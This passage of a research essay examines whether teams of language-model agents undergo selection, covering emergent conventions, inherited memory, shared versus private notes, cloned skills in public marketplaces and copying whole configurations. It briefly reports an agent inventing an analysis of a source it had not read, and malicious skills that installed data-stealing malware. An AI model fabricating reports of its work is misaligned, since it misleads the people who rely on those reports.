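|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 |

In a group of three, one early chance match fills a large part of every agent's memory, and the other agents soon adopt the same choice. Such accidents cancel out in a group of 1,000, so the model's own biases determine the outcome. More than nine tenths of the variance is gone at a group size of 100, although F_ST is still 1, meaning that all the remaining variance is between groups.

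The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also change which word won. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Large groups on different models could settle on different words. For "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his", so among very large groups the choice of model may be the only source of variation. Most AI teams are small enough for chance to affect the outcome, given that Codex allows six open threads by default. But a real team usually has a lead, which can announce a convention, whereas in the simulation any two agents could meet and all had equal influence.

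Some groups that start out identical hardly diverge. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same society of 50 agents ten times. Each agent had its own personality description and memory. The agents had no task, but they could post, send messages and form groups on three simulated social platforms. In every run, they contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the society as a whole, 32 were stable across the runs, even though the agents' experiences differed. Switching the model or the set of personalities often changed the society far more than rerunning it did.

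The same seems to hold for teams that learn from their work. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta-Team, a system in which agents revise their own instructions, their notes on teammates and the team's shared rules after each task. The researchers put one starting team through this process three separate times. On three benchmarks, the resulting teams' scores had standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.4 points, while repeated evaluations of the original team, before any learning, varied by 1.8 to 2.1 points. Learning separately therefore added no visible variation in success beyond the kind of rerun noise that Hwang and colleagues found in AGORA. However, three runs give only a rough estimate, and the teams may have reached similar scores with quite different rules. They also learned from the same kinds of task, which teams at two different companies would not.

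Unlike most office work, cooperation and word choice reinforce themselves. The more agents use a word, the more the others benefit from using it too. A correct way to repair a program works whatever other agents do, so separate teams will tend to find it independently. Teams that start out identical are therefore more likely to diverge in their conventions than in their skills, and a company rarely has a reason to keep a team for its conventions. The Claude societies are an exception that matters for selection, because they settled into two states with very different payoffs.

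### Which differences a copy inherits

A habit that exists only in one session's context ends with the session. A habit can affect selection between teams only if it is saved in notes, later sessions load those notes, and anyone who copies the team copies the notes too. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines heritable memory as memory that is durable enough to reload, influential enough to shape behaviour and portable enough to affect later agents or versions.

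Suppose a group of ten GPT-4o agents in the word game has settled on "White", and someone copies the group without its memories. The copy has a 72% chance of settling on "African", the same chance it would have if the original group had chosen "African". Team heritability for this trait is therefore zero, even though the copy has the same model, prompt and number of agents. If the copy includes the memories, its agents start out agreeing on "White".

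Alisch and colleagues tested how much an agent's behaviour depends on such notes. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian personality to one of their societies and paired it with each of twenty ordinary agents. In each pair they swapped either the personality descriptions or the accumulated memories, then gave the agents personality tests. Either swap moved an agent's results about 60% of the way toward the other agent's, and swapping memories moved them slightly farther. When the researchers swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories in a running society, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn on. A company that copies a team's prompts without its notes may therefore lose much of what made the team distinctive. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same extreme agent took part in all twenty pairs, and a milder personality might affect an agent's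 notes less.

An agent's behaviour can depend on how much it remembers as well as what it remembers. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a simulated two-dimensional space and chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Even a very short memory sharply reduced cooperation, and with longer memories the agents mostly defected. The effect was much weaker when the agents had no assigned personalities. Memory length is usually a setting in the scaffold, so it creates variation between teams only if companies change the default.

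Memory may also make differences between teams easier to detect. *MemBubble* (2026) examines how memory of past interactions reduces the variety of a model's answers to open-ended tasks. If two teams have different histories, and each team's notes narrow its answers toward its own history, each team will vary less from run to run while the gap between them remains. Measured differences would then be due less to chance and more to the notes, which a copy of the team can inherit. *MemBubble* used fixed histories, so it does not show what happens as agents keep adding to their notes.

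### Memory shared inside a team

Shared memory can make teams more or less alike, depending on who shares it. Suppose there are 100 teams of four agents, and each agent has a 10% chance this month of learning a useful lesson, for example that a certain test command hangs. The table breaks down the variance in which agents have the lesson.

| Who can read an agent's notes | Share of agents with the lesson | Between-team variance | Within-team variance |
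|---|---|---|---|
| Only that agent | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| The agent's own team | 0.34 | 0.226 | 0 |
| All 100 teams | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With private notes, each agent has a 0.1 chance of having the lesson, so the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A quarter of that lies between teams because each team average covers four independent agents. With team notes, all four members have the lesson if at least one finds it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. Members of a team no longer differ in whether they have the lesson, and between-team variance is ten times what it was with private notes. With a store that everyone can read, at least one of the 400 agents is practically certain to find the lesson, so every team gets it.

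Pooling memory across teams is attractive because every team benefits from a lesson at once, without waiting for companies to discover which teams work better and copy them. However, a false lesson reaches every team just as quickly.

Separate team notes preserve a difference only until the other teams make the same discovery. If each agent's chance of discovering the lesson stays at 10% a month, 92% of the teams will have it after six months, and the between-team variance will have dropped to 0.07. Differences last longer when a lesson is rare or comes from work that only one team does.

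According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, early systems gave each agent in a team its own notes and let agents exchange messages. Later systems added common stores, which reduced duplicated effort but brought clutter, clashes when agents wrote at the same time, and poor control over which roles could read what. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a hybrid in which each agent keeps its own record of past tasks, while the team shares its procedures and a list of what each agent is good at. They expect private notes to protect specialisation, and common notes to promote reuse but leave agents with more irrelevant material to search through.

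Hao and colleagues compared three ways for a team to learn from its past work. In the centralised version, one model read every agent's complete record and proposed changes. In the partitioned version, a separate model read each agent's record, and these models did not share information. In the collaborative version, which is Meta-Team, agents kept their own records and questioned one another about what had gone wrong.

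| How the team learned | Software tasks solved (%) | Score on research reports (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| It did not learn | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| Partitioned | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Centralised | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| Collaborative | 53.9 | 55.8 |

Isolating agents from their teammates was the least useful way for them to learn, probably because one agent's mistake often shows up only in another agent's work. But a complete shared record also has a drawback. In a test on 220 recorded failures, the researchers asked each version to find the agent and the step responsible. The centralised version beat the partitioned one on records of up to 128,000 tokens but lost to it on longer ones, even though the model could read every record in full. The collaborative version did best on both the shorter and the longer records.

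Meta-Team stores the agents' lessons in the team's scaffold, so anyone who copies the scaffold inherits them. On one set of long tasks, for instance, the team recruited two extra workers. Copying a scaffold can therefore pass on differences between teams, although Meta-Team's three separate runs differed little in success.

### Different tasks, different agents

Copies of a model behave alike partly because they receive the same inputs. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), agents that ran on the same model and saw the same instructions, history and feedback made very similar, sometimes identical, guesses. The system in *EVOCHAMBER* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes identical agents diverge by giving them different work.

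EvoChamber starts with 20 agents that have the same model and no notes. For each task it picks three: the agent with the best record on that type of problem, one whose strengths complement the first agent's, and one that has had little practice with such problems. The agents write down what they learned, and the system updates their records. An agent that happens to do well on an early geometry problem is more likely to lead on the next one, which gives it more experience and increases its advantage. On a sequence of 382 competition problems, different agents became the leading specialists for different sets of problems.

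The researchers repeated this with two other orderings of the tasks, and a different agent became the main specialist on the largest set each time. But the degree of specialisation was nearly the same, averaging 0.131, 0.114 and 0.123 on a scale where 0 means that all agents lead equally often and 1 means that a single agent always leads. If agent 3 is the geometry specialist in one pool and agent 12 in another, both pools still have a geometry specialist, and a company has no reason to prefer either. EvoChamber therefore creates variation between agents but very little between pools. Pools at an insurer and a games studio might well differ because their tasks would, but then part of each pool's advantage would be its fit to one company's work.

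Zhang and colleagues argue that giving every lesson to every agent would erase specialisation. EvoChamber instead adds a lesson only to the notes of agents that score below the median on the type of problem it covers. When they switched this transfer off, accuracy on a mixed set of tasks fell from 87.1% to 76.3%, so some sharing helped. MemCollab, a rival system that gives all agents the same lessons, scored 83.2%, but it also differs from EvoChamber in other ways. A fairer test would change only which agents receive the lessons and measure how specialised they become.

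EvoChamber also copies its strongest agents and removes weak ones. That is selection inside the pool, which Clarke's policing mechanisms would limit.

### Sharing between lineages

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing between lines of descent. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold to produce a successor. The successors form a family tree whose branches don't learn from each other. In the new method, two parents pool their past code changes, failed attempts, logs and results, and each uses the pool to write an improved version of itself.

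Scores were much higher with sharing than with isolation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the best agent under sharing solved 71.0%, compared with 56.7% for isolated lineages that had produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues identified nine new tools that accounted for most of the progress. The best agent under sharing had eight of them, while the best isolated agent had five. Other isolated branches had invented the four it lacked but did not share them. Sharing also sped up repairs. When the researchers planted a fault in an agent's scaffold, an isolated agent took five rounds on average to fix it, while an agent paired with a partner without the fault took 1.4.

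The paper calls a group of agents the "fundamental unit of evolution", but its algorithm scores and ranks single agents. An agent's score is

score = performance × √novelty

where performance is the share of tasks it solves, and novelty is its average distance from the four agents that solve the most similar sets of tasks. The two highest-scoring agents become the next parents, whether or not they have ever been in a group together. Their successors go into a common archive one by one. No group has a score of its own, and the method never keeps, copies or retires a group. The two agents don't work on shared tasks either, so they are not a team in the sense used here. Selection acts on agents, and each new pair comes from a mixed pool. The 14-point gain is strong evidence that lineages benefit from each other's discoveries, but it is not evidence about selection between groups.

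Novelty is a factor in choosing parents, but Weng and colleagues do not report whether the agents became more or less alike over time. Their ancestor counts suggest that the top agents under sharing had almost the same ancestry, as one would expect if sharing makes lineages alike. Under sharing, the best agent drew on the work of 17 earlier agents, and the other four in the top five added only one more, for a total of 18. With isolated lineages, the best agent drew on nine and the top five together drew on 16. Similar ancestry does not guarantee similar behaviour, however, and the success rates of the top five spanned about 13 points under sharing and 12 under isolation.

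Weng and colleagues expect the archive to keep growing more varied as the process continues. An archive that never discards a working agent can grow more varied even while the agents that reproduce become more alike, and only the agents that reproduce matter for further selection.

### The case for partial isolation

A mixture of sharing and isolation may work better than either extreme if sharing spreads discoveries and isolation preserves variety. David Lazer and Allan Friedman made this argument in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), using a simulation of agents searching for a good solution to a complex problem where small changes often lead to a dead end. An agent could copy a more successful neighbour or try a change of its own. When information travelled quickly through the network, the agents did better at first but worse in the long run, because they all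 copied the same fairly good solution and stopped looking. Slower networks preserved a variety of solutions for longer. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected networks did best.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported a similar effect in people. Groups of the same size developed solutions to a computer-based task. Members of fully connected groups could see everyone's work, while members of partially connected groups could see only some of it. People tended to copy whoever was most successful, so the fully connected groups soon lost their variety. The partially connected groups kept several lines of development going, and some of these groups reached complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

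The result depends on the task and on how people behave. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a complex landscape, and the groups whose networks spread information fastest did best. Well-connected participants explored more, unlike Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents. Vallinder and Hughes cite one experiment with language models in which denser networks made the agents' stories more alike, and another in which groups with a suitable network structure were better at inventing things in a video game.

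Engineers have long used partial isolation in evolutionary search. In an island model, a program splits its candidate solutions into separate populations, called islands, improves each one independently and occasionally moves a candidate between them. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), used islands of programs written by a language model. At intervals it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with one good program from a surviving island. This resembles founding a population from a single parent, and the islands stayed separate between restarts.

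A small extension of the mixing formula gives an idea of how little sharing it takes to make teams alike. Let V be the between-team variance of some measurable trait. Each round, mixing at rate m multiplies V by (1 − m)², and the teams' separate experience then adds new variance v. The two effects balance when

V = v / [1 − (1 − m)²]

With complete mixing, the only variance between teams is v, the amount added in the last round. At a mixing rate of 0.1, the teams maintain about 5 times that much, and at 0.01 about 50 times. Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore removes about nine tenths of the variance. But a useful lesson may need to reach a team only once, if the team recognises and keeps it. This favours rare and selective exchange over a store that every team reads every day. The formula assumes that new differences are independent and that selection is weak, so it is only a guide.

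The success of Group-Evolving Agents is compatible with all of this. Weng and colleagues compared sharing with complete isolation and tested nothing in between. Their method also ran for only 30 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, and based on Lazer and Friedman's simulation, we would expect whichever method spreads information faster to lead early on.

### Choosing what to share

Cuadros and colleagues propose governed memory, a system that decides separately whether to share each memory. It has four layers. Each agent keeps private notes that support its role. A common layer holds lessons and rules that should affect several agents. An archive holds background material, and a fourth layer holds the current state of each project. A private note can enter the common layer only after a review of the evidence for it, and the system records who approved it and which earlier version it replaced. In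 the mixing formula, the rate can then be high for a safety rule and zero for the habits that make one agent a good critic.

The proposal tries to share enough memory that agents don't repeat each other's errors, but not so much that they become alike, make the same mistakes and spread false memories. It compares four ways to decide what goes into common memory: no review, automatic tests, written principles that software enforces, and approval by a person. The "artificial selection" in the title refers to this choice of memories, not to selection among teams. Tests work well for things that are easy to measure, such as speed. A human reviewer can use judgement or consider the value of keeping roles distinct, but is slow and brings in personal biases. One reviewer with firm preferences could make many teams alike as effectively as a shared memory with no review could.

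The evidence comes from a single system run by one operator. By late April 2026 it had 12 event records, ten of them approved, and eight principles, all approved by the operator. Before the review process was introduced, three false entries stayed in memory until an audit found them. Afterwards, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it had not read, and the operator added a rule about abstaining in response. When a new agent joined, it could read the common notes while its own stayed separate, but nobody measured whether the agents' behaviour remained distinct. Cuadros and colleagues say that their records illustrate the design but do not show that it works better than the alternatives. Testing that would require several similar teams, some with governed memory and some without.

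### Walls between customers

Most isolation between companies' teams exists to protect confidential information. An agent's notes may contain source code, customer records or product plans, so companies want a vendor to keep those notes from other customers' agents. Vendors do this with separate accounts and access controls, and contracts often bar them from training shared models on the material. These measures aren't meant to preserve variety, but they hold the mixing rate for stored memory at or near zero. They are therefore a demarcation mechanism in Clarke's sense, like the immune reaction between *Botryllus* colonies.

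To isolate teams, developers have to separate every place where agents can write. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents a store that the prompt described to each as its own workspace. Two of the agents each had half of the information for a calculation, and nobody told them that other agents existed. When all four shared one store, both of these agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another. This never happened when each agent had a private store that looked the same. A cache or folder that two teams can both write to may therefore carry lessons between them even if no one intended it to. Abrahamsson and colleagues advise developers to separate such stores and log their use.

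Privacy rules don't block everything that spreads between companies. A new base model, a changed default or a popular public skill still reaches teams at different companies, and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. The rules also usually restrict sharing between companies rather than between teams in the same company. If a bank lets all 30 of its agent teams read one memory store, those teams will grow more alike but still differ from teams at other banks, so most of the variation in what teams have learned will be between companies.

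Isolation between companies preserves a difference between teams but also stops it from spreading to other companies, as with the fine-tunes that OpenAI keeps on its own servers. Inside a company, the owner can avoid this problem by giving each team its own memory store during daily work and copying the whole store when it sets up a successor.

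## Does copying a successful configuration reproduce a team or erase variation?

A company reproduces a team only when it sets up a new one from the first team's whole configuration, including its prompts, skills and memory store. The new team can then develop differently from the first. People might also describe two other practices as copying what works. A company can install one good skill from the first team in its existing teams, which spreads the skill without creating a new team. A vendor can change a default, which alters every customer's team at once, even if nobody has compared the teams.

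### Three routes to the same success rate

Suppose ten companies each run one configuration, and the configurations succeed on 50%, 52% and so on up to 68% of their tasks. The mean is 59% and the variance is 33. Assume for now that a copy does exactly as well as the original. The table uses the version of the Price equation that counts teams to show three ways all ten teams could reach 68%. A team that carries on counts as its own successor.

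| How the ten teams reach 68% | Successors of the best team | Selection, Cov(W, Z) | Change between parent and successor, E[W D] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine companies replace their teams with copies of the best one | 10 | +9 | 0 |
| Nine companies keep their teams and install the one skill that made the best team better | 1 | 0 | +9 |
| The vendor turns that skill on for everyone | 1 | 0 | +9 |

The mean rises by 9 points and the variance falls to zero in all three cases, but selection between teams causes this only when companies copy the whole team. When companies install the skill, each makes its own decision, and some may prefer a different skill. When the vendor changes the default, it decides for every company and may choose badly. If a new default put every team at 60%, the mean would rise by only one point, the variance would still fall to zero, and the four best configurations would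 be lost.

### Why further selection needs new variation

Once the best configuration has replaced the rest, every team succeeds 68% of the time, and that rate will not improve until someone changes a configuration.

The companies could instead replace only the two worst configurations with copies of the best. The mean then rises to 62.4 and the variance falls to 24.6, which leaves enough variation for another round of copying to raise the mean again. If they keep doing this, the mean goes to 65.0, 66.8, 67.8 and finally 68, while the variance falls to 13.0, 4.2, 0.4 and zero. Slow copying reaches the same ceiling as immediate copying, with each round gaining less than the one before. Its advantage is that the other configurations stay in use longer, and their owners may improve them. If the company at 64% finds a change worth 6 points after two rounds, the others can copy a 70% configuration.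 Under immediate copying, the 64% configuration would already be gone, and the same change might not work in its replacement.

Slow copying is also safer when companies can't be sure which configuration is best. Suppose they test each one on 20 tasks, and results vary as much between runs as they did in AGORA. The best configuration will get the top score only about 30% of the time, and the top scorer's true success rate will average about 64%. If every company copies the top scorer, they will usually lose the best configuration for good.

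Copying one part of a team can produce a team better than any that existed before, which copying whole teams cannot. Suppose 4 points of the best team's success come from one skill, which would help the other nine teams just as much. After they install it, the mean is 62.6%, and the variance is 27.2 because the teams still differ in everything else. The team that was at 66% is now at 70%, higher than any team before, and the skill's original owner has dropped to joint second, so companies that now copy the best team will copy a team that borrowed the skill.

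### When a vendor changes a default

A new default can also reveal differences that customers had already created. Suppose 100 teams use a product whose default is high reasoning effort. Twenty customers have explicitly set the level to high and 80 have left the setting alone, so all the teams behave the same. If the vendor lowers the default to medium, 80 teams change and 20 don't, and the between-team variance rises from zero to 0.16. If the vendor restores the old default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in April 2026, the variance disappears again. Selection could act on the difference only in the weeks between the two changes, if companies noticed that the high-effort teams did better and copied them.

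Companies can protect a configuration from some of these changes by fixing the versions of its parts. Sentry's *dotagents* describes a tool, still in beta, that lets a project list the skills its agents need and lock their versions. In Paperclip, an open-source application for managing teams of agents, a company can check whether a skill it took from GitHub has changed and decide whether to pull the new version. Locking a skill keeps a team as it was, but the team also misses any improvements to that skill.

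### Copying a whole team

Paperclip lets users both found a team and copy a part. It calls a team a "company", which has an organisation chart, goals and a budget. According to Paperclip's *Back up and restore a company*, a user can save a company as a folder of text files containing its description, agents' instructions, projects, skills and list of issues to work on. Paperclip's *Export & Import* explains that importing the folder creates a new company unless the user names an existing one. The user can also export only selected skills. Paperclip's *Company Commands* adds that a package can be imported into a company that is already running, so users can spread parts this way.

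Paperclip publishes ready-made companies on GitHub, and its website has advertised a marketplace for them with the slogan "Download a business". If a thousand customers import the same template, it is reproduced a thousand times, but the copies will hardly vary until their owners edit them. A template can also become popular without any record of success, because its author can publish it before anyone has run it.

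Even a whole-company package omits some things. Open Skill Index's *Paperclip company-creator* prohibits these packages from containing passwords or other secrets, file paths from the author's machine, or database identifiers. The new company has to connect to its own accounts and data, so it may perform worse or better than the original from the first day.

### How many public skills are copies?

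Skills are the easiest part of a configuration to study because people have published more than two million of them. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for copies among 137,470 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. They found that 20,016 files, or 14.6%, were exact duplicates. To find edited copies, they compared descriptions, instructions and code separately, then used a statistical model to estimate from the similarities the probability that two skills were clones. With a strict threshold of 0.80, 66.8% of the skills had at least one clone, rising to 89.0% with a threshold of 0.60.

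Of the 1.06 million clone pairs, 95.3% had two different authors, so similar skills belong to many different owners, whose teams may be more alike as a result. Some of those owners are accounts that republish other people's work, but 56.1% of skills still had a clone after the researchers removed the ten largest accounts. The 95.3% figure is not evidence that authors prefer to copy from strangers, because two skills picked at random would nearly always have different authors too, given that the ten most prolific authors produced only a quarter of the collection. Large families also dominate any count of pairs, since 100 copies of a skill make 4,950 pairs and two copies make one.

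The 66.8% may be too high. The model scored about 5 billion pairs, so if it wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in 10,000, that would produce 500,000 false clones, nearly half of the total. The researchers' main test set contained only 150 unrelated pairs, too few to detect such a low error rate. But they deliberately made most of those pairs hard to tell apart, and the model may make far fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that similar skills need not share an ancestor. Two people who write instructions for the same tool will use many of the same words.

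### Why estimates of duplication disagree

Other studies report very different amounts of duplication. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classed 11.5% of 216,938 skills as near-duplicates. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) found that 46.3% of listings on the marketplace skills.sh shared a name with another listing. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6.3% of software-engineering skills appeared on more than one of four marketplaces.

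| Study | Skills | What counts as redundant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 137,470 | An extra copy of an identical file | 14.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 137,470 | A probable clone of another skill | 66.8% |
| Sha and colleagues | 216,938 | The same text as another skill | 4.5% |
| Sha and colleagues | 216,938 | At least 80% overlap in five-word sequences | 11.5% |
| Ling and colleagues | 40,285 | The same name as another skill | 46.3% |
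| Cao and colleagues | 11,497 | A listing on more than one marketplace | 6.3% |

Differences between the collections explain part of the gap. Just over half of Sha and colleagues' library consists of skills that a program wrote from journal articles and technical documents, and these contain almost no duplicates. Of the skills they found by searching code on GitHub, 26.9% were near-duplicates. The two studies also count duplicates differently. If two files are identical, Zhu and colleagues count one redundant file, while Sha and colleagues count two.

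Small differences in definition can also decide whether a skill counts as a copy. Zhu and colleagues describe a spreadsheet skill of about 10,600 characters that another author copied, leaving the instructions unchanged and adding about 2,700 characters. The original text makes up just under 80% of the new version, so this obvious copy would probably miss the 80% threshold that Sha and colleagues used. Matching by name can mistake unrelated skills for copies when two people independently choose the name "code-review", and it misses copies that have been renamed. Cao and colleagues matched skills across marketplaces by the address of their code repository, so a copy in a new repository would count as a different skill.

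Software that compares the meaning of texts does not reliably show whether two skills are the same. Sha and colleagues tried seven such models on their library, and the share of skills flagged as similar ranged from 49% to 93%. When the researchers read some of the pairs rated most similar, they found different skills on related topics. Ling and colleagues relied on names for much the same reason.

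These figures describe what people publish, but a team's behaviour depends on what its owner installs. In Ling and colleagues' data, web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings but about 12% of installs, an estimate based on their average number of installs. A marketplace can therefore offer a wide variety of skills while many teams use the same few.

### Do edited copies supply new variation?

Copies of a skill usually differ. Zhu and colleagues found differences in 97% of pairs of skills with the same name. These edits could give selection new variation to act on, but only if they affect how well a team performs. One author copied a 17,056-character skill for making animated images and added a single line assigning it to a category, which is unlikely to affect performance. Another author moved all 26 blocks of code out of a security-testing skill and replaced its instructions with links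 to 24 separate files, which could easily change how an agent uses it.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether a more complete version of each skill existed. In families of at least three skills with the same name, 67% of skills had a counterpart that equaled or exceeded them in length, number of code blocks and amount of prose, and exceeded them on at least one of these measures. This doesn't show that authors keep improving what they copy, because, as the researchers warn, completeness is not quality. An experiment in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning. It gave agents 87 tasks with and without skills, and found that compact skills raised success by 19.0 points, whereas the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. Some of the shorter versions that Zhu and colleagues call superseded may therefore be better.

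Agents can also write new skills themselves. In three of Li and colleagues' set-ups, agents did 8 to 12 points worse with skills they had just written than with no skills at all. These agents used Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may write better skills. But selection can still bring improvement when most changes are harmful, provided that companies discard the failures. Suppose all ten companies have adopted the 68% configuration and each one edits its copy. If the edits lower success by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean drops to 67%, but the best of the ten will typically be between 71% and 72%. If the other companies then copied that one, all ten would exceed the original 68%.

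Edits can also help a skill's author at the expense of the teams that install it. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that 22 of the skills installed a data-stealing program from a malware campaign called ClawHavoc. Closely related skills contained the same legitimate instructions, usually without the malware. A team's owner may install a malicious skill because it looks like a useful one.

### Does success travel?

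Li and colleagues' results suggest that it is unrealistic to assume, as we have so far, that every copy does as well as the original. They gave the same expert-written skills to 18 combinations of model and scaffold, and the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved, but the gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in the open-source scaffold OpenHands.

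The same addition can change which team is better. In OpenHands without skills, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 41.1% of tasks and GLM 5.1 solved 32.7%. With skills, Gemini solved 48.2% and GLM solved 58.4%. A company that chose the higher scorer before installing the skills would have picked Gemini, which solved fewer tasks than GLM once they were installed.

Giving all 18 combinations the same skills did not make their success rates more alike, either. The variance rose from 91 to 125, mostly because one weak model gained very little. Without that model, the variance stayed at about 75. The combinations still had different models and scaffolds, and some used the skills better than others. Sharing one part of a configuration therefore doesn't necessarily erase the variation in success that comes from the other parts.

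On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills lowered the average success rate. Some prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed, some replaced a better approach the agent would have taken on its own, and some led the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. A skill that suited the problem it was written for had no instructions for recognising when it didn't apply.

A configuration may also depend on one company's code, data or staff. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 138,133 public skills after removing exact copies, and many appeared to come from a single task, project or conversation. Automatic checks found at least one defect in 91.8% of the skills, but the checks counted cosmetic faults, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading. Only 5.8% contained a model name, file path or system command that tied them to a particular environment.

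Such references are easy to fix, but local knowledge is harder to transfer. Zhang and colleagues read 419 skills from popular projects in which the checks had found no defects, and found that they consistently recorded the conventions of a particular project or service. The more specific a skill is to one project, the less useful it is to another. Cao and colleagues similarly call for new ways to package as skills the work of deciding what a program should do and how to design it, because this work depends so heavily on context. And if a team succeeds because an experienced employee corrects its mistakes, copying its files won't reproduce those corrections.

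In the example of the ten companies, suppose half of the variance reflects how well each configuration suits the company that uses it. The best configuration is 9 points above average at its own company, but at another company we should expect only half of that advantage, which gives a success rate of about 63.5%. The companies at 64% and 66% would probably do worse if they adopted it. The adopters' results would still vary because their circumstances do, but nobody could use those differences to select between configurations, since every company would have the same one.

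### Could AI firms copy themselves whole?

This problem is more severe for human firms. Gwern Branwen asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Corporations vary in efficiency, and selection occurs when some go bankrupt, but Branwen argues that they lack replication. A large firm can set up a new one, but the new firm may have none of what made its parent good, because that depended on particular people.

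Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that firms staffed entirely by AI would not have this limitation. Their workers and managers would be software, so an owner could copy a whole team, including its skills and ways of working together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel expects firms to copy "whatever collection of talent has proven most effective", whether that is one worker or a whole organisation. If so, teams would reproduce in the full sense, and selection could act on features that no single agent has.

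Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and there are reasons to doubt it. A firm also consists of contracts, licences, customers and a reputation, which nobody can copy with the files. The contrast with human firms is less sharp than Branwen suggests, since franchise chains reproduce their menus, training and shop layouts in thousands of places. Patel expects private data and other intellectual property to become more valuable once labour is easy to copy. An owner could multiply its own teams freely, but a rival could not copy them without the data.

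Patel also predicts a central AI that constantly absorbs what its copies have learned and passes it on to all of them, which would weaken selection between teams. In the mixing formula, that is a rate close to 1. The firm would learn very quickly, but its teams would have few lasting differences, so it would matter little which team the firm copied.

Easy copying might also reduce the number of firms. If one firm could set up a branch in every market, there would be little left for selection between firms to act on. Patel thinks this is possible but not inevitable, and draws on Branwen's view that profit and loss correct a firm whose internal plans have drifted from reality. But bankruptcy is crude feedback. Branwen points out that a firm makes millions or billions of decisions, and that its failure doesn't show which were wrong. An automated firm could find out more easily by running two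 copies of a team that differ in one respect and comparing them. Patel also suggests that a firm might give more money and computing power to departments that perform well. That would create selection between departments, even if the firm had no competitors.

### Why organisations grow alike without reproducing

Branwen asks why the best firms don't spread, whereas *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, asks why organisations in the same field become so similar. The two observations are compatible, because a bank can adopt a rival's job titles, committees and software and still be less efficient. DiMaggio and Powell describe a paradox in which managers act rationally to change their own organisations and together make them more alike. They attribute this to coercion, imitation and professional norms, all of which could affect AI teams.

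Coercion comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. If a large customer requires its suppliers' agents to ask a person before deleting any data, all the suppliers' teams will adopt that rule, whether it helps or hurts their results. A vendor that retires a base model has similar power over the teams that use it.

Imitation is a common response to uncertainty, so a company that has tried a few configurations for only a week may copy a well-known firm instead of relying on its own results. Sha and colleagues found one skill for making presentations, word for word, in 41 repositories. In their library, 65.0% of a small collection of hand-picked GitHub skills were near-duplicates, compared with 26.9% of the much larger collection from the code search. Popular skills do seem to attract more copies, so a skill can become common without improving anyone's results.

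Professional norms spread through training, guides and standards. Zhang and colleagues found that 98.8% of the skills they examined had a header in the format the official specification prescribes. This similarity is probably harmless, since two skills with the same header format can contain completely different instructions. Norms would reduce useful variation more if engineers everywhere learned the same way to divide work between agents and stopped trying others.

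Imitation is also limited to what companies can see. They can see published skills, templates and conference talks about how famous firms run their agents, but rarely the notes and instructions inside a rival's team. Even in open-source projects, where anyone can read the instruction files, hardly any of those files duplicate another owner's.

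## What happens when whole teams are selected?

Biologists began selecting among whole groups of animals in the 1970s and later did the same with communities of microbes. They score each group, start new groups from the best ones and discard the rest. Some of these experiments changed the groups greatly within a few generations. Others had little effect, usually because the new groups did not resemble the ones they came from.

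### Beetles, hens and quail

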